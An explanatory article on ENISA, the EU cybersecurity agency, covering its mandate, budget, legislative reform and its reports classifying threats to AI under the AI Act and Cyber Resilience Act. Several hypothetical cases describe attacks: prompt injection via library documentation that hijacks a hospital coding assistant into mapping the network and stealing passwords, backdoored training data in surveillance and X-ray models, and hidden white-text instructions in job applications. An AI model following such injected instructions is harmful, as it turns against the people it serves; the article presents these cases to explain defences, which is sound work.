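# ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, and its work on securing AI

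## What ENISA is and what it means by securing AI

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is the EU's centre of expertise on the security of computers, networks and the services that depend on them. It advises the EU's institutions and the 27 member states, helps national cybersecurity teams work together, and runs a few shared services. Since 2020 it has also published reports on how to protect artificial intelligence from attack. ENISA is not a regulator, so companies that build AI models do not need its permission and it cannot punish them.

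### Origins, seat and size

The EU created ENISA in March 2004 through Regulation 460/2004, under the name European Network and Information Security Agency. It began full operations on 1 September 2005 in Heraklion, on Crete. Its early mandates ran for fixed terms, and in 2007 the European commissioner Viviane Reding proposed merging it into a new telecoms authority. The Cybersecurity Act, Regulation 2019/881, made the agency permanent when it came into force on 27 June 2019. The Act also gave ENISA a role in certification, in which an independent body tests a product against agreed security requirements and vouches for the result.

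ENISA has its headquarters in Athens and an office in Brussels. Its management board decided to close the old Heraklion office on 30 June 2026, mainly to save money. Juhan Lepassaar, an Estonian, has been executive director since October 2019.

The agency is small for the number of tasks that EU laws give it. Its budget for 2026 is €27.2 million, of which €26.5 million is a subsidy from the EU and the rest comes from non-EU countries that take part in its work. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) lists a total of €51.2 million for 2025. The drop is due to bookkeeping, because the 2025 total included €24.5 million in outside contributions, mostly for projects, and the 2026 budget has only a placeholder for them. The subsidy rose by about 2%.

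ENISA's 2026 budget covers 83 temporary posts, the same as in 2025. The agency also has contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. In its *Single Programming Document 2026–2028*, ENISA (2026) put its staff at 130 in 2024, excluding people paid from project money. Its reviews for 2023 to 2025 found that it needed another 41.5 full-time staff to do everything expected of it, and that about half of that need was critical or highly critical. Between 2021 and 2024 it reallocated 20 posts internally, giving priority to operational work. It now believes it cannot reallocate more, because further cuts to administration would damage functions such as IT security and procurement.

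### What it can and cannot do

Much of ENISA's work is advisory. The agency helps governments carry out EU cybersecurity laws, trains people, organises exercises and publishes guidance. It also provides the secretariat for two networks. The CSIRTs Network links the national teams that respond to computer security incidents, and EU-CyCLONe links the authorities that manage large-scale cyber crises.

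The services are newer. The European Vulnerability Database, open to the public since May 2025, lists known software flaws, whether attackers are exploiting them, and what can be done about them. ENISA also manages the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private firms ready to help after a serious attack. Ukraine gained access to it on 15 June 2026, according to Telecompaper's *EU includes Ukraine in Cybersecurity Reserve*.

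ENISA drafts cybersecurity certification schemes, each of which sets security requirements and testing rules for one kind of product or service. The Commission requests a scheme, and ENISA prepares a candidate with the help of experts and national authorities. The Commission then adopts the candidate, amends it or takes no action. Accredited bodies in the member states do the testing. The EU has adopted only one scheme, the 2024 EUCC, which covers products such as chips and smart cards. ENISA is working on schemes for digital identity wallets, managed security services, cloud services and 5G networks, but none specifically for AI systems.

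ENISA has no enforcement powers, so it cannot fine a company, inspect an AI developer or order a model off the market. National authorities hold most such powers in the EU and supervise companies and public services in their own countries. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, oversees the providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. CERT-EU defends the networks of the EU's own institutions. The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, in Bucharest, funds and coordinates research.

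### Three meanings of "AI and cybersecurity"

People use the phrase "AI and cybersecurity" for three different things, and ENISA's work is hard to follow without keeping them apart.

*Security of AI* means protecting an AI system, its data and its supply chain from attack or tampering. This includes stopping an attacker from slipping false records into a diagnostic model's training data.

*AI for cybersecurity* means using AI to defend other systems, for instance by finding and fixing flaws in software before anyone exploits them.

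An *AI-enabled attack* is an attack in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, whether or not the target contains any AI. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write ten thousand convincing emails to steal a town council's passwords.

Official titles rarely make clear which of these is meant. The Commission's Cybersecurity and AI Action Plan of July 2026 covers at least two. Telecompaper's *EU rolls out AI cybersecurity action plan* describes it as countering the use of AI to automate attacks and promoting AI that prevents them. ENISA's AI reports of 2020, 2021 and 2023 are mainly about the security of AI, whereas the tasks the agency took on in 2026 have more to do with attack and defence using AI.

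An example shows how the division works. Suppose a hospital's software team uses a coding assistant, a language model that can read files, write code and run commands on the team's computers. An attacker publishes a small software library and hides instructions in its documentation that only an AI assistant is likely to follow. When a developer asks the assistant to install the library, it reads the documentation, follows the hidden instructions as if they came from the developer, and opens a connection to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The attacker then directs the assistant to map the hospital's network, collect passwords and write code to break into the patient records.

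The hijacking is a failure in the security of AI. Restrictions on the assistant might have stopped it, such as requiring a human to approve its commands or blocking its internet access while it reads material from strangers. Once the assistant starts to map the network, the hospital also faces an AI-enabled attack. This is true even though the tool belongs to the victim, because the definition depends on how the attacker uses it. The most important protections at this stage are ordinary network defences, such as keeping patient records on a separate network from the developers' machines.

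This case does not yet involve AI for cybersecurity, because the assistant's job was to write code, not to guard anything. If the hospital had run an AI monitor that spotted the mapping and cut the connection, all three notions would apply, and the monitor would be one more AI system to secure.

Small changes to the example change which notion applies. If the assistant only leaks a password and the attacker then logs in by hand, the case concerns security of AI alone. If the attacker uses their own model and gets in through an outdated mail server, it is an AI-enabled attack and the hospital's assistant is irrelevant. The three notions therefore fit the steps of an incident better than whole incidents, and a hospital that asks only whether it suffered an AI attack may fix the wrong thing.

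ENISA's part in such a case would be limited, and it could not make the assistant's maker change the product. If the assistant had a flaw that its maker could fix, ENISA could list the flaw in its database. If the national authorities asked for help from the Cybersecurity Reserve, ENISA would assess the request. It could also offer hospitals general guidance. The Commission has proposed a European support centre for that sector, and ENISA has committed its expertise to the plan.

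### How an ENISA report comes about, and why it binds nobody

ENISA's work on the security of AI consists mostly of reports. Their topics come from a yearly work programme, which the management board approves after consulting an advisory group of outside experts. The executive director can set up an ad hoc working group on a technical subject, with specialists from companies, universities and national authorities, and ENISA set one up for AI in 2020. The specialists supply material and comment on drafts, ENISA's staff or contractors write the reports, and outside reviewers read them before publication. This gives a small agency access to expertise it could not have on its own staff. It probably also favours broad catalogues, on which many experts can agree, over firm rankings of what matters most.

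ENISA's reports on AI have no legal force, so a company does not break the law by ignoring one. The EU treaties make regulations, directives and decisions binding, but the Cybersecurity Act gives ENISA no power to issue binding rules to companies or governments. ENISA therefore labels its publications as "intended for information purposes only".

ENISA's advice can still lead to obligations when other organisations use it. The Commission may write it into a legal act, or a standards body may include it in a standard. A national regulator may consult it when judging whether a company's precautions were adequate, and a buyer may put it into a contract. In each case the obligation comes from the other organisation, which can use as much or as little of ENISA's text as it likes.

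### The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act

Stakeholders disagreed about whether ENISA should have stronger powers before the Commission had proposed anything. Amazon was among the opponents of giving the agency regulatory power, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). The think tank interface argued that ENISA's tasks did not match its resources, and that one remedy was to narrow its mandate considerably to fit them.

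On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2019 Act and enlarge the agency's role, under the working name Cybersecurity Act 2. ENISA would issue early alerts about threats, set up a helpdesk for victims of ransomware (software that locks up data until the owner pays) and take a larger part in the CSIRTs Network. Each member state would send it two experts, and it could raise part of its income through fees. The main change to certification would be speed. ENISA would normally have one year to deliver a candidate scheme after a request, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the package. Past experience suggests that this will be difficult, since the Commission requested the cloud scheme in 2019 and it is still unfinished. Part of that delay had little to do with ENISA, because governments and cloud companies disagree on whether providers should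 have to be free of non-EU control.

A companion bill would amend the NIS2 Directive, the EU's law on cybersecurity in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. ENISA would analyse risks that cross borders and recommend that national supervisors form joint teams. It could assist or take part in their joint supervisory actions, but only on request, according to the law firm CMS's *Strengthening EU cyber resilience*. This is the closest the package comes to making ENISA an inspector. Under the Commission's draft of a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus, companies would report cyber incidents through a single entry point run by ENISA. EU governments agreed their position on the bill's reporting rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

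Governments support the aim of the new Cybersecurity Act but have doubts about the means. A progress report of 22 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), records general support for stronger operational help from ENISA, along with requests for clarification on the early alerts, the ransomware helpdesk, the agency's place in the CSIRTs Network, the fees and the voting rules of the management board. Several governments questioned the burden of lending experts to the agency. Two experts from each of 27 countries would add 54 people to a staff of about 130, but each would leave a national authority that is competing for the same scarce people. Several governments also asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal has the right legal basis.

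Parliament's lead negotiator, the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová, wants ENISA to have a larger operational role, Tar (2026) reported in August in *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*. Business groups have different priorities. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents the technology industry, would like ENISA to be a trusted hub for coordination. The employers' federation BusinessEurope, in *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026), judges the law by whether it reduces the burden on companies that already have to comply with several overlapping cybersecurity acts. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society, supports the reform but warns about ENISA's workforce, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

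Staffing is the harder problem. By its own assessment, ENISA could not fully staff its existing tasks, and adding duties without more permanent posts would widen the shortfall. Parliament's research service examined the Commission's impact assessment for the whole package and found a strong case for reform but several gaps in the analysis, according to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*.

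The most politically contested part of the regulation has little to do with ENISA. The Commission wanted the power to name whole countries as cybersecurity risks, which most observers took to mean China. The governments dropped the idea at the end of November 2026 for fear of Chinese retaliation, according to Politico reporting summarised in Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that individual suppliers such as Huawei could still face restrictions. ENISA's new mandate is in the same bill, so a dispute over Chinese equipment can delay it.

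As of early December 2026, the proposal is still under negotiation. In April, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported a provisional timetable in which Parliament's industry committee would vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March. Parliament and the governments must then agree on a common text. ENISA works under the 2019 Act until that text becomes law.

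## How ENISA classifies threats to AI and defences against them

ENISA's three main reports on the security of AI build on one another. The 2020 report lists what needs protecting in an AI system and what could go wrong with it. The 2021 report adds defences and looks more closely at attacks on machine learning, in which a system learns from data instead of following a programmer's rules. The 2023 report places those defences within an organisation's wider security work.

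### The 2020 report: assets and threats

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) starts from the ordinary risk-management idea that harm occurs when a threat exploits a weakness in something of value. ENISA calls anything that needs protection an asset, and it finds the assets by following an AI system through 12 stages.

An organisation first defines its business goal. It then collects data, explores it, cleans and converts it, and selects the features that matter most. Next it chooses or builds a model, trains it and tunes the settings that the model does not learn during training. It may also start from a model that someone else has trained, an approach called transfer learning. It then deploys the model, maintains it as conditions change, and assesses its value to the business. Real projects often skip or repeat some of these stages.

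ENISA sorts the assets into six categories:

- data, such as training and test sets
- models, including their algorithms and internal parameters
- actors, such as data scientists, cloud providers and users
- processes, such as labelling and training
- environment and tools, such as software libraries and processors
- artefacts, a mixed group that includes access lists, data policies and model designs

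Listing people as assets makes sense because a careless engineer or a dishonest data supplier can do as much damage to a model as an outside hacker.

The threats fall into eight categories, which ENISA took from its general list of cyber threats:

- nefarious activity and abuse, meaning deliberate attacks on systems
- eavesdropping, interception and hijacking of communications
- physical attacks
- unintentional damage
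- failures or malfunctions
- outages
- disasters, such as floods and earthquakes
- legal threats, such as a supplier's breach of contract or of data protection law

ENISA describes 74 threats under these headings. Some appear more than once, because the same damage can be deliberate or accidental. The range is wide enough to include dependence on a single supplier, which ENISA concedes is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat.

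One of ENISA's tables lists the stages at which each asset matters. Another lists the kinds of asset that each threat affects, and whether the threat harms confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and results correct) or availability (keeping the system running). Further tables match threats to stages. Training data, for example, matters when an organisation selects a model, trains it or adapts someone else's. One threat to it is a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the trained model misbehave when the pattern appears in its input. In ENISA's example, an attacker adds an image with a certain pixel pattern, labelled "policeman", to the training data of a surveillance system. The attacker can later walk past the camera with a gun, wearing a T-shirt with that pattern, without setting off an alarm. The tables list this as a threat to data that harms integrity, and ENISA adds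 that a loss of integrity can in turn affect safety and accountability.

The catalogue is thorough, but its entries overlap. Data poisoning, data tampering, label manipulation, manipulation of labelled data and backdoor attacks all have separate entries, and one act of sabotage could fit several. The entry for data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, lists processes, tools and models as the affected assets but omits data. ENISA does not estimate how likely each threat is, because that depends on the sector. For the same reason, it barely attempts the last step of its method, checking whether a system is vulnerable. The 2020 report is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a guide to allocating a security budget.

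### The 2021 report: attacks and controls

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) is narrower, covering attacks on the algorithms themselves but not threats to the supporting infrastructure. The team reviewed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and interviewed the members of ENISA's AI working group.

The team picked 40 of the most common algorithms from this material and sorted them mainly by the type of problem they address and how they learn. The problem types are computer vision, language and speech, and "classic data science", which mostly means tables of figures. The algorithms learn from labelled examples, from unlabelled data, or by trial and error. The team also noted whether a human can understand an algorithm's decisions and whether it gives a probability with each answer, which an attacker can exploit. The list runs from linear regression,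 a basic statistical method, to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. ENISA filed GPT-3 under classification, the task of assigning inputs to categories, although the model is mainly used to generate text.

ENISA then identified six main threats and seven more specific ones beneath them. The main ones are:

| Threat | How it works |
|---|---|
| Evasion | The attacker makes small changes to an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. |
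| Oracle attack | The attacker sends the model many chosen inputs and studies the outputs, in order to copy the model or learn about its training data. |
| Poisoning | The attacker alters the training data or the model so that it misbehaves in a chosen way. |
| Model or data disclosure | The model's internals or its data leak out, for instance through weak access controls. |
| Compromise of components | The attacker tampers with a software library or tool that the system depends on. |
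| Failure or malfunction | The system stops working, for instance because of human error or an input designed to use up computing time. |

Model theft can fall under two of these headings. An attacker can exploit a disclosure by copying files from a badly protected server, or carry out an oracle attack by reconstructing the model from its answers, which even strong file protection would not prevent. ENISA accepts that one could treat oracle attacks as a kind of disclosure, but it keeps them separate because they work so differently.

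Evasion and oracle attacks happen once the model is in use, but poisoning can happen at eight of the ten stages in this report's shorter lifecycle, starting with data collection. A defender who first considers security at launch may therefore be too late.

ENISA lists the weaknesses that make each threat possible and, for each weakness, one or more security controls, which are measures that prevent an attack or limit its damage. Of the 37 controls, 11 are organisational, such as giving people only the access they need and including AI systems in plans for responding to incidents. Ten are technical, such as checking software libraries for known flaws. The other 16 are specific to machine learning. They include training a model on examples of manipulated inputs, limiting how much its answers reveal, and training on data held in several places without bringing the data together.

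The evidence behind these groups of controls is uneven. ENISA drew the general controls largely from ISO 27001 and NIST 800-53, two widely used security standards, and most of the specialised ones from research papers. It acknowledges that nobody had validated the specialised controls in depth or compared them in a standard way. One of the specialised controls it suggests against evasion is defensive distillation, which trains a second neural network on the first one's output probabilities. The researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had already shown by 2017 that stronger attacks defeat it.

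Controls can also make a model worse at its job. ENISA warns that differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can influence a result, can greatly reduce performance. A model whose decisions are easy to understand may be easier to fool. Withholding a classifier's probabilities and giving only its answer tells attackers less, but it also prevents users such as doctors from seeing how sure the model is. It may also give little protection, because researchers have mounted attacks with very little information. ENISA concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that defences should be in proportion to the threat. That is sensible advice, but each organisation has to work out the trade-off with little data.

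### The 2023 report: three layers

The earlier reports did not cover the whole life of an AI system, the infrastructure around it or every part of its supply chain. The Commission asked ENISA to help identify practices that went beyond machine learning. Polemi and Praça (2023) responded with *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, a report for ENISA that arranges existing advice in three layers.

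The bottom layer is general cybersecurity. An AI system runs on computers and networks like any other software, so an organisation should begin with ordinary risk management, security standards and the laws that already apply to it. The middle layer is specific to AI and reuses much of the 2020 and 2021 reports, including the asset categories and most of the main threats. The top layer covers energy, health, cars and telecommunications, the sectors for which the authors found relevant guidance.

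Polemi and Praça offered the framework as a collection of good practices to use until technical standards were ready. The AI Act, then still a proposal, would rely on those standards to specify what its cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems meant in practice. Standards take years to write, and the authors expected that these would probably not be ready when the law came into force. They also write that no new standards or laws are needed, only guidelines and tools. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument unless they meant general cybersecurity standards, which were plentiful.

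Some evidence supported starting with the bottom layer. Polemi and Praça cite a 2022 study of 139 people who worked with machine learning in industry. Most of the attacks the participants reported were on ordinary computer infrastructure. Only 2.1% (about three people) reported evasion and 1.4% (about two) reported poisoning. Numbers this small are weak evidence of the true rates, and an organisation may never notice that someone has poisoned its data. The figures also date from before language models came into wide use.

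The framework defines threats more broadly than the earlier reports. It counts bias, unfairness and a lack of explainability as social threats to AI systems, alongside technical threats such as poisoning. An attacker can introduce bias by corrupting data, but most bias arises without an attacker, and a security team that takes responsibility for it may lack the skills and authority to fix it.

The section on cars draws on a 2021 study by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study describes five hypothetical attacks on self-driving vehicles. Two target machine learning, one by altering images to confuse the recognition of signs and lanes, and the other by poisoning the training data for detecting stop signs. In the other three, an attacker intercepts messages to the planning software, spreads malicious firmware from a manufacturer's hacked servers, or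 jams sensors and fakes satellite navigation signals. Ordinary security measures are the main defence against these three. In 2023 ENISA published separate studies of AI in medical imaging and in forecasting electricity demand.

Polemi and Praça also surveyed the national authorities responsible for AI or cybersecurity, using a questionnaire based on the framework, the draft AI Act and the EU's coordinated plan on AI. They asked what cybersecurity requirements for AI each country had, and how the authorities checked and enforced them or planned to. They concluded that the authorities were poorly prepared and needed further measures. This was more than a year before the AI Act came into force in August 2024, so many authorities did not yet know which duties they would have.

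### A poisoned image classifier

A hypothetical case shows how the three reports fit together. A hospital trains a model to pick out the chest X-rays that need urgent attention, and an outside contractor labels the training images. An attacker takes over the contractor's account and adds X-rays of diseased lungs, each with a small white mark in one corner and the label "healthy". The model learns to associate the mark with healthy lungs. It still does well in tests because none of the test images has the mark. Anyone who can add the mark to a scan can then make the model miss a disease.

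With the 2020 report, the hospital can identify the assets involved, which are the labelled images, the trained model and the contractor. The threat is a backdoor attack on training data, which the report classes as nefarious activity that harms integrity. The hospital can also use the tables to find the stages at which labelling and training take place. It does not yet know what to do about the threat.

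The 2021 report treats the attack as poisoning, which it links to 11 weaknesses and 13 controls. Eight of the 13 controls are general measures that suit almost any software, such as restricting access and checking where data comes from. These could have stopped the attacker from using the contractor's account, or at least limited what the account could change.

Some other controls would do little in this case. A larger training set dilutes bad examples, but ENISA notes that this works better against attacks that lower a model's overall performance than against backdoors. Another technique discards training examples that make the model less accurate, but it might well keep the marked X-rays because they barely reduce accuracy on normal images.

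A technique called STRIP is more promising. The hospital would overlay other images on each X-ray and check whether the model's answer changes. The answer should vary for a normal X-ray but stay "healthy" for a marked one. However, ENISA warns that the computing time may make the method impractical for large datasets.

The 2023 framework sorts these measures into layers. Protecting the contractor's account and the server that stores the images belongs to the bottom layer, and searching for poisoned images belongs to the middle one. In the top layer, Polemi and Praça include a section on health, but it is mostly about connected devices such as insulin pumps, which attackers can reach through the device itself, its communications or its software. The section refers to EU guidance on the security of medical devices but does not discuss poisoned scans. ENISA's separate study of medical imaging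 is closer to the hospital's problem.

### Where prompt injection fits

The three reports cover the earlier case of the hospital's coding assistant, which an attacker hijacked through a software library's documentation, less well. The term for this attack, "prompt injection", dates from September 2022, so it could not have appeared in the first two reports. Polemi and Praça did not list it among the main machine-learning threats in 2023 either.

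Parts of the scheme still apply. The attack happens after deployment. It harms integrity first, then confidentiality once the attacker starts collecting passwords. The general controls also still work well, because they limit what an intruder can reach, whether the intruder is a person or a hijacked assistant.

Of the 2021 threats, evasion is the closest to prompt injection, since in both cases the attacker manipulates what the model receives. ENISA describes evasion as a small disturbance that works like an optical illusion, whereas a prompt injection can be a plain sentence that the model interprets correctly but wrongly follows as if it came from its user. As a defence against evasion, adding random noise to an image may spoil a carefully calculated disturbance. But an assistant needs readable text to do its work, so an instruction hidden in that text stays readable too. Training the model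 on examples of prompt injection or screening documents before it processes them can help, but neither method catches every attack.

ENISA intended "compromise of components" for the libraries that developers use to build an AI system, so the category doesn't fit this case well, even though the attacker published a malicious library. The assistant only read about that library while working, and its own software could be sound.

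The biggest gap is in limiting what the assistant is allowed to do. The 2021 controls on access mostly protect the model and its data from people. For instance, a user who can send questions to a model should not be able to change its settings. With an agent, the hospital also has to protect its other systems from the model, which can run commands and open files. The 2020 list of assets does not separately cover an agent's tools, permissions, memory or task instructions. A hospital could extend the principle of minimum access to the assistant and require human approval before risky actions, but it would have to think of both measures itself.

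Newer catalogues cover this directly. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The list also has a separate entry for "excessive agency", where a system has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. The 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute, separates generative AI from models that only predict or classify. It also distinguishes attacks that a user types in from those hidden in outside material, such as the library's documentation.

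ENISA covers floods, unreliable suppliers and missing documentation at length, while OWASP and NIST cover them less. A hospital can still use ENISA's asset list to inventory what it has to protect. For the coding assistant, the hospital would do better to start with OWASP, and to decide which commands the assistant may run before considering which documents it reads.

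## ENISA's part in the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and their standards

The controls in ENISA's reports are voluntary, but two EU laws make some of the same precautions compulsory. The AI Act covers AI systems in sensitive uses, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Both laws state aims and leave most of the technical detail to standards, which ENISA advises on but does not write.

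### From a legal aim to a technical standard

EU product laws usually describe a result without prescribing a method. The AI Act, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but does not specify which tests a system must pass. To fill in such details, the Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications).

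A committee of experts, many of them from companies, drafts the standard. National standards bodies then comment and vote on it. CEN and CENELEC, which often work together, have members from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. If the Commission accepts the final text, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The text is then a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law. Most companies prefer the standard, so whoever writes it has a large say in what the law means in practice.

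ENISA has no vote in this process. It can comment on drafts, survey existing standards and point out gaps, but the committees decide what to do with its advice.

### What the AI Act requires, and ENISA's place in it

High-risk AI systems include those that rank job applicants, grade exams or help run critical infrastructure. Article 15 of the AI Act requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

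- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data
- flaws in the model

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act listed only data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, and required measures only to "prevent and control" them. The final Act's list is closer to ENISA's 2021 catalogue, which already included poisoned models and attacks on confidentiality. The Act requires these measures only "where appropriate", so each provider still judges which defences its system needs.

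The AI Act gives ENISA a small role. Recital 78 says that the Commission should cooperate with the agency on the cybersecurity of AI systems, but recitals do not create legal duties. Article 67 makes ENISA a permanent member of the advisory forum, alongside the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the three standards bodies. The forum advises the Commission and a board of national representatives, and the Commission must consult it when preparing a standardisation request. ENISA can therefore comment before the standards are drafted, but it does not decide whether AI systems comply with the Act.

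Certification could give ENISA more influence. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system with a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the parts of Article 15 that the certificate covers. In 2023 ENISA was examining whether a scheme for AI was needed and feasible, according to its *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*. It is still not preparing one, so this route remains unused.

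### The Single Reporting Platform

Under the CRA, ENISA has a service to run. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event through its Single Reporting Platform. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker has reliably been shown to have used without the system owner's permission. The other is a severe incident affecting a product's security, such as a break-in at the server that sends out its updates. The deadlines are:

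| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Notification with a first assessment | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

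The manufacturer sends its report to one national CSIRT, usually the one in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions. ENISA normally receives the report at the same time. The CSIRT then passes the report to CSIRTs in other countries where the product is sold.

Suppose the maker of the coding assistant in the earlier hospital example sells it as software that customers install, and learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that attackers are hijacking it with hidden instructions, known as prompt injection. The CRA defines vulnerabilities broadly enough that this weakness probably counts. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so the maker would probably have to treat a partial measure, such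 as requiring human approval for risky commands, as the mitigation.

In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists warned that intelligence agencies could misuse the collected reports of unfixed flaws and that hackers could steal them. The final law partly addresses this concern by letting a CSIRT delay sharing a report in "particularly exceptional circumstances", when ENISA at first receives only part of the information. The national CSIRT still receives the details, so the concern about government access remains.

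The platform opened on time but without all its planned functions. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu notes that ENISA published the platform's web address only the day before it opened. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in mid-October, the platform worked only in English and had no interface through which a company's own software could file reports. It also could not take voluntary reports, such as those about near misses or flaws that nobody had yet exploited. ComplexDiscovery, a trade news site, pointed out that in its tender, worth up to €11 million over four years, ENISA had asked for voluntary reporting in the initial version.

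The platform also had a misleading counter, which set the deadline for the 72-hour notification at 48 hours after the early warning, even if the manufacturer had sent that warning early. A company that sent it after one hour would appear overdue after 49 hours, although it legally had until hour 72. ENISA said it would correct this in a later release. It upgraded the platform on 20 October, changing among other things how companies invite more staff to file reports, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

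Companies can still file compulsory reports despite these problems. The German government's first review found that the reporting processes were working but that testing bodies and capacity were a problem, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A better test of the system will be whether the reports help authorities contain attacks. By September 2028, ENISA must submit a first report on trends to the NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together EU governments.

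ENISA also runs a helpdesk under the CRA, mainly for smaller companies. If the manufacturer agrees, it adds reported flaws to the European Vulnerability Database once they are public. It can give technical advice to the national authorities that enforce the law and propose joint product checks to them. In 2026, the European Commission told its expert group on the CRA that ENISA had also published technical advisories and a draft guide to secure design.

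### What ENISA found in existing standards

ENISA began studying standards for AI before either law was final. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the agency, surveyed published and planned standards to see how well they would support the draft AI Act. It concentrated on CEN, CENELEC, ETSI and the international bodies ISO and IEC, because the EU could adopt their work as harmonised standards. Many drafts were not open to outsiders, so the report could assess little more than their titles.

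ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* concluded that general standards already cover part of AI security. It argued that AI is essentially software, so much of what protects software also protects AI. It singled out ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, on managing information security, and ISO 9001, on managing quality. For instance, a company that already controls who can change its files has some protection against data poisoning. The standards may call this protection against "data manipulation", so an AI developer may not realise that it applies. The paper therefore recommended guidance on applying existing standards to AI, and a common vocabulary.

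They also found several gaps:

- *Tracing data and components.* A model may combine data from many sources with parts made by other companies. Standards covered the tracing of processes better than the tracing of this material.
- *Measuring and testing.* Machine learning always makes some errors, and small changes to an input can cause large changes in the output. Standards did not fully specify how to measure this or how to tell an ordinary error from an attack.
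- *Immature defences.* Protection against poisoning and adversarial examples was still a research subject, and results were often hard to compare. Systems that keep learning while in use were especially difficult, because someone would have to check new data continuously.
- *Competence of assessors.* No standard adequately described the skills needed to test or certify the security of AI systems.

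Another problem was that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to an organisation, whereas the AI Act regulates individual systems. A well-run company can still sell a model that is easy to fool, so the paper also called for an analysis of each system, with standards for particular sectors where necessary.

They warned that AI committees and security committees might write competing standards on the same subject. A single standard would also have to deal with conflicting aims. For example, explaining more about how a system works can help both its users and its attackers.

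ENISA and the Joint Research Centre did a similar exercise for the CRA. Their *Cyber Resilience Act Requirements Standards Mapping* (2024) matched each security requirement in the draft law to existing standards and noted what those standards left out. They found that existing standards covered the requirements at least partly, but that no single standard covered them all. In 2025 the Commission requested 41 standards for the CRA, some general and others for particular products such as password managers.

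### One product under both laws

Suppose a company sells a program that employers install on their own servers to rank job applications. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and the CRA also covers the program as a software product. Without a rule linking the two laws, the company might have to prove the program's security twice.

Article 12 of the CRA provides that rule. The program counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if the company satisfies three conditions:

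1. The product meets the CRA's security requirements, such as having secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale.
2. The company handles vulnerabilities properly, for instance by keeping a list of the program's software components and issuing security updates.
3. The company's declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

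The third condition prevents the company from ignoring threats specific to AI. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a white background, telling the program's language model to rank the application first. Encrypted storage and timely updates would not stop this. The company would have to consider the attack when assessing risks and show that its defences are adequate.

Article 12 of the CRA covers only cybersecurity. If the program ranks women lower because past managers preferred men, the CRA does not determine whether the program is lawful. The AI Act's rules on data, accuracy and human oversight still apply, as do the laws against discrimination.

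The company can assess this program itself, using the AI Act's procedure for both sets of cybersecurity requirements. The CRA is stricter about some products it classes as important or critical. For example, an identity management system that also rated employees' behaviour could be both important under the CRA and high-risk under the AI Act. If the company sold such a system without fully applying the relevant harmonised standards, an outside body would have to check that it met the CRA requirements. The company could still assess its compliance with the rest of its AI Act duties itself.

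This arrangement does not cover the hospital's X-ray model from the earlier example, because the CRA excludes medical devices. The model's maker would have to meet Article 15 directly, as well as the EU's rules on medical devices.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act take effect in stages. The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. That omnibus is separate from the Digital Omnibus bill on incident reporting.

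| Date | What applies |
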